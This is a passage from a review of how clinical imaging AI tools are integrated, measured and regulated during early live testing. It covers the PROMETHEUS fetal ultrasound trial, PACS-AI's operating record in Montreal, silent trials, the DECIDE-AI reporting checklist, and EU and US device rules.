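Even when a result arrives on time, the clinician may have to turn away from the patient to see it, log in to another system, or spend longer checking it than doing the job by hand. The Copenhagen group measured none of this, but two later projects provide some figures: a randomised trial in London that used almost the same equipment, and PACS-AI's record in daily use at the Montreal Heart Institute.

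### From a separate tablet to the hospital's own viewer

A tablet beside the scanner requires the least access, since the hospital only has to allow a cable in the video output and a small computer in the room. But the tablet divides the operator's attention, because they have to look away from the live picture to read it.

With an overlay on the device's own screen, like the Würzburg group's, the doctor doesn't have to look away, but the overlay is harder to ignore than a tablet. A false box may cover healthy tissue or draw the eye away from a real polyp. The hospital also has to let the live video pass through a research computer.

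Radiologists read finished scans in a PACS viewer, so the nearest equivalent of the tablet is a separate website. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (Hawkins, Olson and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The team added buttons in the PACS viewer to open the matching results on a research site. Radiologists could reach the results from their usual screen, and the output of unproven models stayed out of the patient's record.

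UCSF tried three models this way. The first outlined brain tumours on MRI. Radiologists had asked for results within ten minutes of sending a scan, and they received them in 2.9 minutes on average. One neuroradiologist found 65 examinations, sent them to the model and received the results in 3.1 hours. The second model outlined the liver for transplant planning in under ten minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand, and clinicians then needed one to five minutes to review each case. The third looked for hip fractures on X-rays. It took 20 seconds per examination, but a member of staff spent another minute checking that the images were suitable, so timing only the model would have left out three-quarters of the total time.

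The brain tumour results supported the model's adoption for routine use at UCSF. But Hawkins and colleagues doubt that a separate website is the long-term solution, because they see every extra mouse click as an obstacle. They also warn that getting permission to connect research software to hospital systems can be slow and uncertain.

PACS-AI also writes its results back to the archive and shows them in a viewer clinicians already know. It can also flag a patient on the list of examinations, so a doctor learns of a worrying result without opening the examination. But each hospital has to connect the platform to its own PACS and network and provide a server with a suitable graphics processor. Kadoury and colleagues found this daily upkeep harder than the work on the models.

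A tool fits the radiologist's work most closely when it is built into the PACS. *Clinical implementation of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* describes one that outlines brain tumours when the radiologist presses a button in the usual workstation. The outline and a set of measurements appear in under five seconds, and the radiologist can correct the outline with the ordinary drawing tools. Some correction is often necessary, because the tool's median Dice overlap with a neuroradiologist's own outlines was 0.86.

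| Degree of integration | Example | Demand on attention | Access the hospital must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tablet | Copenhagen framework | The operator looks away from the scanner | A video output and space for a computer |
| Overlay on the device's screen | Würzburg polyp detector | The doctor sees every mark, including false ones | A place in the live video path, with a bypass |
| Website opened from the viewer | UCSF | Extra clicks and a second window | Copies of new scans and a button in the viewer |
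| Results in the hospital viewer | PACS-AI | The clinician opens a result or notices a flag | Permission to read from the PACS and write to it |
| Tool inside the PACS | Brain tumour tool | One button, then checking and correcting | Changes to the PACS workstation |

Closer integration is not always better for a first test, because a wrong result saved in the archive may still be there when another doctor opens the file the next year. A research team that uses a tablet instead can unplug it at the end of the session.

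### Turning fit into numbers

Workflow integration is too broad to measure with a single score. The table lists seven quantities that a team can record, with a common mistake for each. The team also needs to record the first three during examinations without the tool, because otherwise it can't tell whether a 15-minute scan is quick or slow for that clinic.

| Quantity | How to record it | Common mistake |
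|---|---|---|
| Task time | Time everything from the start of the examination to the finished report | Timing only the scan, when the tool has moved work to the report |
| Mental workload | Give the clinician a short questionnaire after each examination | Comparing a few people who use the scale differently |
| Interruptions | Count frozen pictures, looks away from the main screen and calls for help | Asking people to remember them afterwards |
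| Share of cases processed | Divide results delivered in time by all suitable examinations | Leaving out examinations that never reached the model |
| Causes of failure | Record one specific reason for every missing result | Labelling them all "software error" |
| Consultation | Divide results that a clinician opened by results available | Counting results that the model produced |
| Agreement | Compare the model with an answer the clinician gave before seeing the output | Relying on whichever results people choose to rate |

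A team with a video tap can get some of these figures with little extra work. The check the web server uses to detect a frozen image can also count the freezes in a recording and add up their length. Counting how often the clinician looks at the tablet requires a camera in the room or an observer with a tally sheet.

The usual questionnaire for mental workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. A person who has just finished a task marks six lines, each running from low to high:

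- mental demand, such as thinking and remembering;
- physical demand;
- time pressure;
- effort;
- frustration;
- performance, which runs from good to poor so that a low mark is the better one.

In the original version, the person also chooses the more important item in each of 15 pairs, and each item's weight depends on these choices. Many researchers skip this step and weight all six items equally. Marks of 60, 30, 55, 60, 30 and 35 out of 100 would then give an overall score of 45.

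A lower score means the task felt easier, but the person may not have done it better. Someone who trusts a faulty tool completely might report very little workload. The average can also hide opposing changes, such as lower mental demand but higher frustration, so a team should publish the six marks as well as the average.

### The PROMETHEUS trial

*Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)* (Day, Matthew and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a tablet-based tool. The tool helps with the scan offered to pregnant women in the UK at about 20 weeks to look for malformations. A small computer mounted on the scanner received video through an HDMI cable, analysed it as it arrived, and sent the output over Wi-Fi to an iPad.

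The tool did the clerical part of the scan and made no diagnosis. In a standard examination, the sonographer froze the picture to save an image of each of 13 standard planes, and took four measurements three times each. In an AI-assisted examination, the software recognised the planes, saved the images and made the measurements while the sonographer kept scanning. The iPad showed a progress bar for each plane and a running estimate of each measurement with its margin of error. Afterwards, the sonographer could accept the suggested image for each plane or choose from eight others.

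The trial had 78 pregnant participants, 26 of them carrying a fetus with congenital heart disease. Two sonographers came to each session. The researchers randomly assigned one to use the tool and the other to scan in the standard way, and each participant had both scans. The 58 sonographers had 15 minutes of training on the day. They did not know which fetuses had heart disease or that the trial was about the heart.

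Each confidence interval in the table gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals are 95% for time and workload and 97.5% for detection.

| Measure | With AI | Standard scan | Difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan time, median | 11.4 min | 19.7 min | 9.3 min shorter on average (7.4 to 11.1) |
| Reporting time, median | 3.9 min | 4.0 min | 0.1 min shorter on average (0.6 shorter to 0.4 longer) |
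| NASA-TLX, median | 35.2 | 46.5 | 10.0 points lower on average (4.6 to 15.4) |
| Heart disease detected | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) | 3.8 points higher (18.9 lower to 26.6 higher) |
| Healthy hearts cleared | 52 of 52 (100%) | 48 of 52 (92.3%) | 7.7 points higher (0.6 lower to 16.0 higher) |

The time saving is convincing because reporting took no longer, even though Day and colleagues counted the image review on the iPad as reporting time. The tool had therefore not just moved the work to the end. They did not record which parts of the scan became shorter, but in an earlier pilot study the saving matched the periods when sonographers froze the screen to measure and save images. The scans were probably shorter because sonographers interrupted them less. Clinics where sonographers measure only once might save less time.

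The workload result is also encouraging, though less certain. Day and colleagues compare the drop with scores from other fields, such as air traffic control, and estimate that it is like moving from the middle of the range to the lowest quarter. A second, one-question scale also showed a lower workload. But the sonographers knew which method they were using, and volunteers testing a new tool may want to like it. Each sonographer also used and rated only one method. Most scanned several participants, and scores from the same sonographer tend to be similar. The trial report describes no adjustment for this, so the true interval may be wider.

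### How much the detection figures can bear

The difference in detecting heart disease amounts to one fetus. With 26 affected fetuses, each one changes the detection rate by almost four percentage points, which is why the interval is so wide. The data are consistent with the tool helping sonographers find 27 more of every hundred affected fetuses or causing them to miss 19 more.

Day and colleagues tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is no worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Their margin was 25 percentage points, which kept the trial small enough to carry out. The worst difference in the interval was 18.9 points, so the tool passed. A drop of that size would be unacceptable in a national screening programme, and the researchers warn that the trial could have missed smaller but clinically important differences.

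The trial's abstract gives higher detection rates, 88.9% with AI and 81.5% without, from a second analysis that counts malformations of any kind, with 27 affected fetuses. The interval for the difference is just as wide, from 15.9 points worse with AI to 30.7 points better. The counts also suggest that at least one of the 24 AI-assisted detections was partly luck. Sonographers using the tool suspected four problems, such as a club foot, that turned out not to exist, and three of those fetuses did have heart disease. If a sonographer missed the heart disease but referred the patient for the nonexistent problem, the second analysis would still count the case as a detection.

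King's College London's announcement, *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in unborn babies more quickly*, puts the result more strongly, saying that sonographers could find abnormalities almost twice as fast "without reducing the accuracy or reliability of diagnoses". But the researchers measured how long whole scans took, not how long it took to find an abnormality, and the intervals are too wide to rule out a loss of accuracy. Several of the investigators co-founded a company, Fraiya, to sell the tool.

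Detection rates may be lower in ordinary clinics than in the trial, with or without the tool. Another clinic had already found every case of heart disease in the trial, so the trial left out the cases that are hardest to see. The sonographers also knew that malformations might be present. Across the UK, only 50.4% of infants who need heart surgery are diagnosed before birth, whereas sonographers detected 76.9% of cases in the trial's standard scans.

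Software or hardware faults in the prototype affected the reporting stage for 11 of the 78 participants, and the trial lost some data as a result. The researchers took a spoken report when a written one was impossible, so they could still include everyone in the detection results. This failure rate is tolerable for a research tool, but a busy clinic would have to repeat or complete the affected work by hand. A trial that left such examinations out of its timings would make the tool look faster than it is.

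Experts who did not know how each image had been acquired also rated the tool's saved images below those chosen by the sonographers. After the trial, the team used a newer model to pick images from the same recordings, and the gap closed for many planes but not all. The recordings had therefore often contained good images that the original software had not selected.

The software's measurements were more repeatable than the sonographers', but its head circumference measurements differed from theirs by 4.94 mm on average. Nobody knows which were closer to the true value. A clinic would need to decide whether to subtract this difference before comparing a fetus's measurements with earlier ones made by hand.

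The iPad was as separate from the scanner as the Copenhagen tablet, yet sonographers worked faster with it, probably because the task was different. A sonographer searching for a plane needs advice from a tool like PCBM immediately and has to look at the tablet to get it. The London tool saved images whether or not anyone was looking, so the sonographer could check the iPad when convenient. A team that can't get access to the main screen may do better to choose a task whose output the clinician can check later than to spend months on closer integration.

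### PACS-AI's operating record

The Montreal Heart Institute runs three PACS-AI models on coronary angiograms, which are X-ray videos of dye flowing through the heart's arteries. CathEF estimates how well the left side of the heart pumps, DeepRV does the same for the right side, and DeepCORO-CLIP looks for narrowed arteries.

Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, these models completed 515 of 607 jobs (84.8%) from 413 examinations. The platform rejected the other 92 for lack of suitable images, so the relevant completion rate depends on what the hospital wants to know. The models completed every job with usable images, but a doctor who expects a result for each patient would still find some missing. Kadoury and colleagues don't say how many of the 413 examinations were affected.

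CathEF and DeepRV each took 4.2 seconds on average, and DeepCORO-CLIP took 18.2 seconds. These figures exclude the time before the platform detects a new examination and the wait for that examination to be complete, so the doctor may wait much longer when a job starts automatically. The useful measure of task time would be the delay from the last image to a visible result.

Producing results is also easier than getting people to read them. Over six months, the number of procedures in which a clinician consulted a result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month. The summer's 413 examinations amount to about 260 a month, so if that rate was typical, clinicians were looking at results for roughly four in ten examinations by the end. That is a respectable share for a voluntary tool, but it doesn't show whether clinicians did anything differently after seeing a result. The hospital could learn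 this by recording whether they ordered another test.

The people who built the platform wrote this report, and its corresponding author is a co-inventor on a pending patent for automated analysis of angiograms. No independent party has audited the figures. The report includes some unflattering details, including defects in other models and the reasons for poor ratings. But its usage data come from one hospital, where the project's leader works and enthusiasm is likely to be high.

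### Why approval is a poor measure of accuracy

In the 13 weeks to August 3, 2026, clinicians at the institute submitted 638 ratings of the models' results, and 498 (78.1%) were positive. The ratings cover only 14.9% of the reports that the models returned, so the positive share shouldn't be read as the models' accuracy.

The approval rate could be very different if clinicians had rated the other 85% of reports. The percentage implies about 4,280 reports in all. Approval across all of them would be 12% if clinicians would have disliked every unrated report, and 97% if they would have liked every one. Neither extreme is plausible, but the ratings alone aren't enough to determine where the true rate falls between them.

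The approval rate depends on who rates the reports and when. Suppose a model returns 1,000 reports, of which 900 are right. Clinicians find most of the correct reports unremarkable and rate one in ten, giving 90 positive ratings. The 100 wrong reports annoy them, so they rate six in ten, giving 60 negative ratings. Approval is then 60%, although the model is right 90% of the time.

Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that clinicians look more often at flagged results and at those that conflict with other findings. Ratings can also be biased upward, because doctors who think a tool is useless may stop opening it, leaving those who like it to rate it. Approval at the institute rose over the 13 weeks, but either a better model or the loss of dissatisfied users could explain the rise. A positive rating also means only that the clinician agreed with the model, so the rating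 is still positive when both missed something.

The figure is especially weak evidence about the three angiogram models because the ratings cover every model on the platform, including some that were running silently. At the summer's job rate, the angiogram models would have produced only about 1,000 of the 4,280 reports.

The reasons for the 140 negative ratings are more useful than the total:

| Reason | Ratings |
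|---|---|
| Missed an important finding | 41 |
| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong set of images or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

About half of the complaints concern the model's answer. The 38 complaints about text and speed concern how the answer reached the clinician, and the team could fix many of them without retraining the model. These counts come from the same selective ratings, so they are useful for deciding what to fix but don't show how common each fault is.

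To estimate accuracy, a hospital could pick 100 cases at random each month and ask a clinician to record an answer for each before seeing the model's. It would then compare both answers with an independent test. This takes more effort than a thumbs-up button, but 100 random cases give a better estimate than several hundred that clinicians chose to rate.

### CathEF and DeepRV during heart attacks

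The Montreal team did use an independent test for CathEF and DeepRV. During an urgent angiogram, doctors want to know how well the heart is pumping, but the usual test, a heart ultrasound, is often unavailable then. Both models estimate the heart's pumping function from the angiogram instead.

Kadoury and colleagues ran CathEF on 207 patients with a heart attack or a related emergency at two Canadian hospitals, and compared its results with an ultrasound done within seven days. Its AUROC was 0.84 for detecting at least mild weakness in the left side of the heart and 0.90 for detecting clear weakness. It performed worse when the blockage was in the right coronary artery.

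DeepRV's performance depends heavily on when the images are taken. Fawzi, Menkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Automated assessment of right ventricular systolic function from coronary angiograms*, report on 82 consecutive patients with a severe type of heart attack. The model's AUROC was 0.68 on the first images, taken before treatment, and 0.83 on images taken after doctors had reopened the blocked artery. It ran successfully through PACS-AI in every case, with a median time of 5.1 seconds.

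The PACS-AI report gives only the higher figure and describes the model as fast enough to use during the procedure. But a doctor deciding early on whether the patient needs a mechanical pump would have only the first images. At the chosen cut-off, DeepRV detected 3 of 10 patients with a weak right side of the heart from those images, and 5 of 13 from the later ones. (The paper's table lists 100 patients for the later images, but the text mentions 82.) The tool runs smoothly and appears in the right place, but it is less accurate on the first images, when its answer might matter most.

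Fawzi and colleagues also tested whether DeepRV helps people read stored angiograms. With its predictions, three cardiologists improved from 72.1% to 77.6% accuracy and a medical student from 43.5% to 64.0%. The model alone scored 79.5%. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because 160 of the 200 patients had a normal right side, so answering "normal" every time would have scored 80% while missing every abnormal case. The readers also had no patient waiting, so the test doesn't show how they would use the tool during an emergency.

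### Good fit and benefit to patients

A tool can be accurate or fit clinical work well without doing both. The retinal system in Thailand was accurate in the laboratory but slowed the clinics down. The London ultrasound tool suited its users well, but nobody knows whether it helps babies. It saved sonographers about nine minutes per scan. They could use that time to examine the heart more closely or talk to the parents, but a hospital under pressure might book more appointments instead, which would change the benefit to each patient. Kadoury and colleagues likewise don't report an effect on patients' health, which they say remains to be established.

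A tool that fits smoothly into the work can also add a risk. Day and colleagues point out that sonographers who rarely save images or measure by hand may lose the skill, and would then struggle when the software fails. They suggest that sonographers still do some scans without the software. A trial in which each person performs at most three scans can't show whether skills decline, so a hospital would have to time and check those manual scans over months or years.

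A much larger trial is now testing the London approach in routine care. Its ISRCTN registry entry, *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), lists a target of 9,566 participants at five English hospital sites. Recruitment began in April 2026, and the study should finish in June 2027. Its two main outcomes are scan length and the share of malformations detected. The researchers will also count referrals and repeat scans and ask staff and patients whether they find the tool acceptable.

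Because malformations are uncommon, even this trial may give an imprecise result. If 2% of the fetuses had one, each group would include about 95 affected fetuses. With detection near 80%, the 95% interval for the difference between groups would extend about 11 points either way, which is half the width of the interval in the first trial but still wide for a screening programme. The AI group will also receive two tools, one to assist during the scan and one to support an expert review afterwards. If detection improves, it won't be clear which tool was responsible.

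## Safeguards and permissions for unproven models

Measuring how an unproven tool fits into clinical work means bringing it close to patients. Before starting, the team needs permission for the study, a lawful way to handle the images, and equipment that is safe to have in the room. It also has to decide how much to test the tool before a clinician sees the output.

### What the Copenhagen group settled first

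Wong and colleagues report three official decisions about their study:

- The regional research ethics committee exempted it from approval.
- The regional data protection authority approved it.
- The Danish authorities received a report on the AI system and decided that it needed no formal approval.

An ethics committee considers the risk to participants and whether they have properly agreed to take part, while a data protection authority considers what happens to their images. Neither decides whether the software needs permission as a medical device, so an exemption from one body doesn't cover the others. Wong and colleagues don't give the reasons for the two exemptions, and another team shouldn't assume that its study would qualify.

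The hospital added its own requirement that the computer comply with an equipment safety standard, IEC 62368-1. To meet it, the group used the mini PC, although each prediction took almost a second longer than on the fastest graphics processor. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the current edition of the standard, "Audio/video, information and communication technology equipment – Part 1: Safety requirements", in May 2023.

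IEC 62368-1 covers ordinary electronics such as computers and televisions. The manufacturer must identify every source of energy that could injure someone, such as mains voltage, a hot surface or a spinning fan, and grade how serious the injury could be. It must then put enough safeguards, such as insulation or a fire-resistant case, between each source and the user. Wong and colleagues don't explain why the mini PC met the hospital's requirement and the faster machines apparently did not.

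A computer that passes this standard may still be unsafe to connect to medical equipment. A separate standard, IEC 60601-1, covers medical electrical equipment and ordinary devices connected to it near a patient. It limits leakage current, the tiny current that can flow through someone who touches a metal part, usually to 100 microamperes in normal operation for parts within a patient's reach. An HDMI cable can connect the computer electrically to the scanner, so a hospital engineer should test the two while they are plugged in together. If the leakage is too high, an isolating transformer may fix this.

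### From recordings to routine care

A team can expose patients to a new model gradually. Each step in the table adds some risk and lets the team answer questions that it couldn't at the previous step.

| Step | Added risk | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | Stored images could leak | Whether the packaged model runs, how fast, and how accurate it is on old cases |
| Silent trial | The software handles new patients' data and connects to working hospital systems | Whether it copes with the clinic's current patients, machines and file formats |
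| Display during extra research scans | A longer or additional examination; false alarm or reassurance | Whether clinicians notice, understand and believe the output |
| Use in routine care | A wrong output can change treatment | What clinicians do differently and, in a large enough trial, whether patients benefit |

In a silent trial, the team has to decide in advance what to do if the hidden output suggests a dangerous problem that the clinicians seem to have missed. If the team tells them, the trial is no longer silent for that patient, and the warning may lead to unnecessary tests because nobody yet knows how often the model is wrong. But saying nothing may leave a real problem untreated. One solution is to have an independent clinician review serious disagreements and contact the treating doctor only if the image itself looks concerning.

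The London ultrasound trial also protected patients by adding research scans to standard care, so a fetus whose malformation went unnoticed in the research scan still had the normal examination. A false finding can frighten participants even so, and the team needs a plan for confirming or dismissing anything it sees.

Routine use can reveal problems that are hard to reproduce in a study. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on clinical AI after the development stage. One study in the review documented a probable case of automation bias, in which a person accepts a computer's answer too readily. Another found that a successful model can appear to get worse. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors prevent the deterioration, the warning looks wrong when checked against the patient's records, and retraining on those records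 could damage a good model.

PACS-AI, the Canadian platform, builds some of this progression into its rules. Kadoury and colleagues require every model to pass a silent evaluation before clinicians can see its results in care. They also publish a readiness level for each group of models:

- R1: the platform can run the model.
- R2: the developers have tested it on their own data.
- R3: researchers have tested it on outside data.
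- R4: a hospital has used it on new patients.

A model that drafts chest X-ray reports is at R1 regardless of how good the reports are. If a model's performance later falls below a set limit for some group of patients, the model goes back to silent testing. If the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version.

### What silent trials have found

The Toronto kidney team used its silent trial to repair the model as well as test it. After fixing the file-format problem, Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on images from the first silent trial and tested it on 711 kidneys from a second. The version that used only images had an AUROC of 0.92. It flagged 99% of the obstructed kidneys but also 48% of the others. Because obstruction was uncommon, only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed. The silent trial let the hospital estimate how many false alarms to expect before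 any family received one.

Few teams have published evidence of this kind. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 28, 2026, and found 1,214 records, but only 18 studies met their criteria. They classed only some of these as direct evidence from live use, and that evidence came mostly from wealthy countries and was weighted towards radiology.

A larger problem is that researchers don't agree on what a silent trial should measure. Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed such trials in *Nature Health* in 2026. According to El Arab and colleagues, the review found substantial differences in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that some trials used measures with little clinical value, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Silent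 testing is therefore weak reassurance unless the developer also reports which patients the trial included, how many cases failed and what the team compared the model's answers with.

Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, wants silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting medical AI. She leads the international project writing guidance for them, so she has an interest in their wider use. But the Toronto result is a good argument for her view, at least for models that read finished images, because a silent trial there kept a useless model from reaching clinicians at little risk to patients.

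### A shadow-testing pipeline for CT

Zhang, LaBelle and colleagues (2023), in *A vendor-agnostic, PACS integrated, and DICOM-compatible software-server pipeline*, offer free software for running this kind of test. They demonstrated it in Baltimore with a model that outlines bleeding in the pelvis after a serious accident. A scan goes through these steps:

1. A radiologist selects the CT scan in the PACS and sends it to a routing program inside the hospital network.
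2. The router picks out the right set of images, removes the patient's identity and sends copies to a research archive and a workstation with a graphics processor.
3. The workstation waits until no new image has arrived for 30 seconds, so that it doesn't start on an incomplete scan. It then combines the images into one 3D file.
4. The model, which runs in a Docker container, outlines the blood.
5. The software converts the outline back to DICOM, calculates the volume in millilitres and sends both to a separate web viewer.

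The whole process took 5 minutes 32 seconds on average. The model took between 2 minutes 41 seconds and 8 minutes 27 seconds, and all the other steps together took no more than 48 seconds. Radiologists often need over 30 minutes to report a whole-body CT after an accident, so the measurement could be ready before they finish. Another group can substitute its own model if that model accepts and returns the same type of 3D file.

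Zhang and colleagues chose a separate viewer to keep research results out of the patient's medical record. The radiologist can still open the result on the workstation used for reading scans, so the test isn't silent. For a silent trial, the hospital would have to deny the treating radiologists access to the viewer until they had signed their reports. It should also send every eligible scan to the model automatically. If radiologists choose the scans, they may pick the interesting ones, and the results won't represent ordinary patients.

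Their study measured time and didn't test how accurate the outlines were on new patients.

### What DECIDE-AI asks of a small live study

Once clinicians see the output, a team has to report more than the model's accuracy. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, present DECIDE-AI, a checklist that 151 experts from 18 countries helped to develop. It has 27 items, of which 17 are specific to AI. Among other things, a team should report:

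- who used the system, how the team recruited them and what training they had;
- which version of the model they used, what data it received and how it displayed its answers;
- how often users agreed with it, and why they departed from its advice;
- every significant error or malfunction, its apparent cause and any possible effect on patients;
- how easy people found the system to use and whether they improved with practice;
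- any change to the software or equipment during the study, with the date and the reason.

The checklist treats clinicians as research participants because their experience can affect the result as much as differences between patients can. In Copenhagen, the participants would therefore include the six medical students and two experts as well as the two pregnant volunteers.

A randomised trial aims to estimate the tool's effect. It assigns patients or clinicians by chance to use the tool or work without it, and needs enough of them to make that estimate. The tool normally has to stay the same throughout, or nobody can tell which version produced the result. In an early study, by contrast, Vasey and colleagues consider a comparison group optional and accept that there will usually be too few participants to prove a benefit. They also allow the team to improve the tool between sessions if it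 does so safely and reports the changes. For example, if the first two users can't read the text on the tablet, the researchers can enlarge it before the third user's session.

DECIDE-AI is a checklist of what researchers should report, and following it doesn't guarantee that a study was run well. It defines "live" use as use in which the decisions the AI supports directly affect patient care, which is narrower than some engineers' definition. A research scan that leaves care unchanged may fall outside DECIDE-AI's definition, but the checklist is still useful for it.

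By this standard, the Copenhagen paper is incomplete. It describes the equipment, the users' experience and what each group saw. But it doesn't list the model's errors during the sessions or explain how the team trained the users and would have handled a misleading prediction. The paper is short, and the team could have put these details in a supplement.

### Device and AI law

How EU device law applies to a test depends heavily on why the team is running it. MDCG's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2023), guidance from a group of national representatives that isn't legally binding, defines a clinical investigation as any systematic study of a device's safety or performance that involves at least one human subject. Software can be a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so even a study with two volunteers may count.

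If the team wants to use the results to obtain a CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the EU, the full rules for clinical investigations apply. Under a Danish order in Retsinformation, the state's legal database, the sponsor of such a study must send identical documents to the medical research ethics committees and the Danish Medicines Agency at the same time. For other investigations, including many academic ones, EU law sets basic requirements and each country can add its own. Germany has created a legal category of "other clinical investigation", according to BfArM, its device regulator. The same mini PC and model could therefore need different paperwork in Copenhagen and Hamburg.

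Work on old recordings is simpler. NAMSA's *MDCG 2021-6 Rev 1*, a consultancy's summary of the EU guidance, explains that retrospective studies aren't clinical investigations, although data protection rules may still apply. NAMSA also warns that a usability test may be one, so a team that only wants to know whether clinicians like the screen may still have to follow the rules. In Britain, MHRA's *GB Flow Chart Accompanying Guidance v3* treats AI studies that use existing data and pose no safety risk to participants as pre-clinical testing. A silent trial is harder to classify because it collects new patients' images without changing their care, so the team should ask the regulator before starting.

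The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but this second exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Replaying recordings in a laboratory is therefore outside the Act. A hospital test may also be outside it if the software serves only research, but a company testing a future product can't rely on the scientific research exemption. The Act leaves existing rules for testing medical devices in place.

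These rules may change, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising EU device law and the list of product laws that links it to the AI Act. Medicoindustrien (2026), the Danish device industry's association, welcomes better coordination between the two laws but strongly opposes giving hospitals wider powers to develop their own devices. Those powers could make it easier for a hospital to keep using a model its own researchers built, without a manufacturer.

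US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules, but not software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration's rules for investigational devices (21 CFR Part 812) set requirements by risk. A study of a device that could seriously harm participants needs approval from the agency and an institutional review board, the US equivalent of an ethics committee. A lower-risk study needs the board's approval and must meet a shorter set of requirements on consent, monitoring and records.

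Some diagnostic tests are exempt from most of Part 812. To qualify, a test must be non-invasive, must not introduce energy into the patient, and must not serve as a diagnosis without confirmation by an established method. A model that reads the scanner's video might qualify if a sonographer independently checks every result. But the exemption depends on how the team uses the model, and the study would normally still need a review board's approval and the participants' consent.

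### Keeping patient images under control

The Copenhagen framework can run locally, so images don't have to cross the internet, where they could leak. But the computer also records video, and if the scanner shows the patient's name on its screen, the name appears in every recorded frame. The team should crop or cover the name before saving the video, encrypt the disk and decide when to delete the files. The results also go to the tablet over Wi-Fi, so the network and the web page both need a password.

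PACS-AI keeps its images and models inside each hospital too. A formal assessment under Québec's health-privacy law found no basic obstacle to using it, and led to seven practices that Kadoury and colleagues now apply at every site:

1. Tell patients about the use of AI in the imaging consent form.
2. Run the platform, and check users' identities, on the hospital's own systems.
3. Record who opened which data, when and why.
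4. Set dates for keeping and destroying data.
5. Write down why the hospital chose each model, and treat its alerts as a reason to look sooner, never as a verdict.
6. Check the settings against local law before starting.
7. Carry out a separate privacy assessment for each site where feasible.

Most of these safeguards would take a small research team very little effort. A one-page log and a deletion date are enough for a few sessions with volunteers. The rule about alerts protects safety as much as privacy, because it limits what a clinician may do based on the model's output alone. Kadoury and colleagues also warn that hosting the software locally doesn't satisfy a hospital's other duties on security, ethics and regulation.

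### Is it fair to test immature tools on patients?

One objection to early live testing is that patients take a risk for a tool that may never help anyone. Researchers could improve the model first and find many faults without putting patients at risk. Replay can expose a crash or a slow computer, and a silent trial can catch a file-format problem like the one in Toronto. Participants may also assume that a hospital wouldn't offer them something unproven, even after reading a consent form.

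Small tests are also poor at detecting rare harm, so a tool may be unsafe even if a handful of volunteers come to no harm. If nothing goes wrong in eight sessions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The team would need about 300 sessions without harm to lower that limit to 1%.

Wong and colleagues answer that early tests find faults before a group has spent years on the wrong design, and they limit their advice to cases where testing is "ethically permissible". In Thailand, a few supervised sessions might have revealed the problem with ungradable images before the system reached eleven clinics. Postponing live use until a tool looks finished can therefore shift the risk to a larger group of patients, possibly with less supervision.

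That reply is convincing for faults that depend on a person seeing the output, but it doesn't justify skipping the safer steps. Wong and colleagues report no silent trial before their sessions, although they could have run one with the same equipment and the tablet switched off. They could also have used a training simulator to test, without a patient, how students learning to find a standard plane interact with the model.

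An early live test is reasonable when the model has passed those checks, the participants know that it is unproven, and their care doesn't depend on its output. An experienced clinician with the authority to stop the session should be present. The team should agree beforehand on reasons to stop, such as a prediction that leads a user to accept an obviously wrong plane, or a participant who wants the scan to end.

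## How early clinic sessions redirect research

An early live test can expose faults in a tool and also change what a research group works on next. Wong and colleagues make this claim after sessions at Rigshospitalet with eight users and two pregnant volunteers in the middle of the third trimester. The researchers had brought a model that recognises good images, and the sessions convinced them that beginners needed more help finding those images.

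### Two volunteers and eight users

Six of the users were senior medical students who knew little about how to scan a fetus. The researchers gave them three levels of help, watched them scan and then interviewed them. An obstetrician and an experienced sonographer tried the tool in separate sessions.

| User | Help from the AI | Individual reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | The verdict on the image and PCBM's reasons, such as a missing landmark | Found the landmark information helpful |
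| Student 2 | The same | Neutral about the reasons |
| Student 3 | Only "standard plane", "close to a standard plane" or "unknown plane" | Struggled to tell what an image still lacked |
| Student 4 | The same | Wanted directions for moving the probe |
| Student 5 | None | Struggled to tell what an image lacked; wished for help |
| Student 6 | None | No individual comment in the paper |
| Obstetrician | The full tool | Used it afterwards to choose images |
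| Sonographer | The full tool | Relied on own judgement; thought beginners would benefit |

All four students with AI help said they could tell from the tool whether they had reached a standard plane. The rest of the time they had trouble working out which part of the fetus they were looking at, so they moved the probe blindly until the tablet showed that they were close to a plane. It did not show which way to go. Students 1, 3 and 4 asked for directions, especially for the femur, which needs a difficult lengthwise view. All four also wanted a higher frame rate so they could move faster.

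The obstetrician did not have this problem. They took a screenshot whenever the image looked like a standard plane, reviewed the screenshots after the scan alongside PCBM's comments, and picked the best ones for the report. The sonographer found the predictions generally accurate but mostly ignored them.

Almost everyone wanted the results on the scanner's own screen, though most accepted the tablet for a test. Wong and colleagues don't report scan times, image scores or how many planes each student found, so their paper can't show whether the four students with AI help scanned better than the two without it.

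### From complaints to a research agenda

The argument that Wong and colleagues draw from the sessions runs roughly as follows:

1. Imaging models usually earn their scores by recognising views that somebody has already found.
2. PCBM could also recognise standard planes in the clinic.
3. The students still struggled, because they couldn't get the probe to the plane.
4. Better recognition would not have solved that problem, so research on ultrasound should put more effort into acquisition, the work of obtaining the image.
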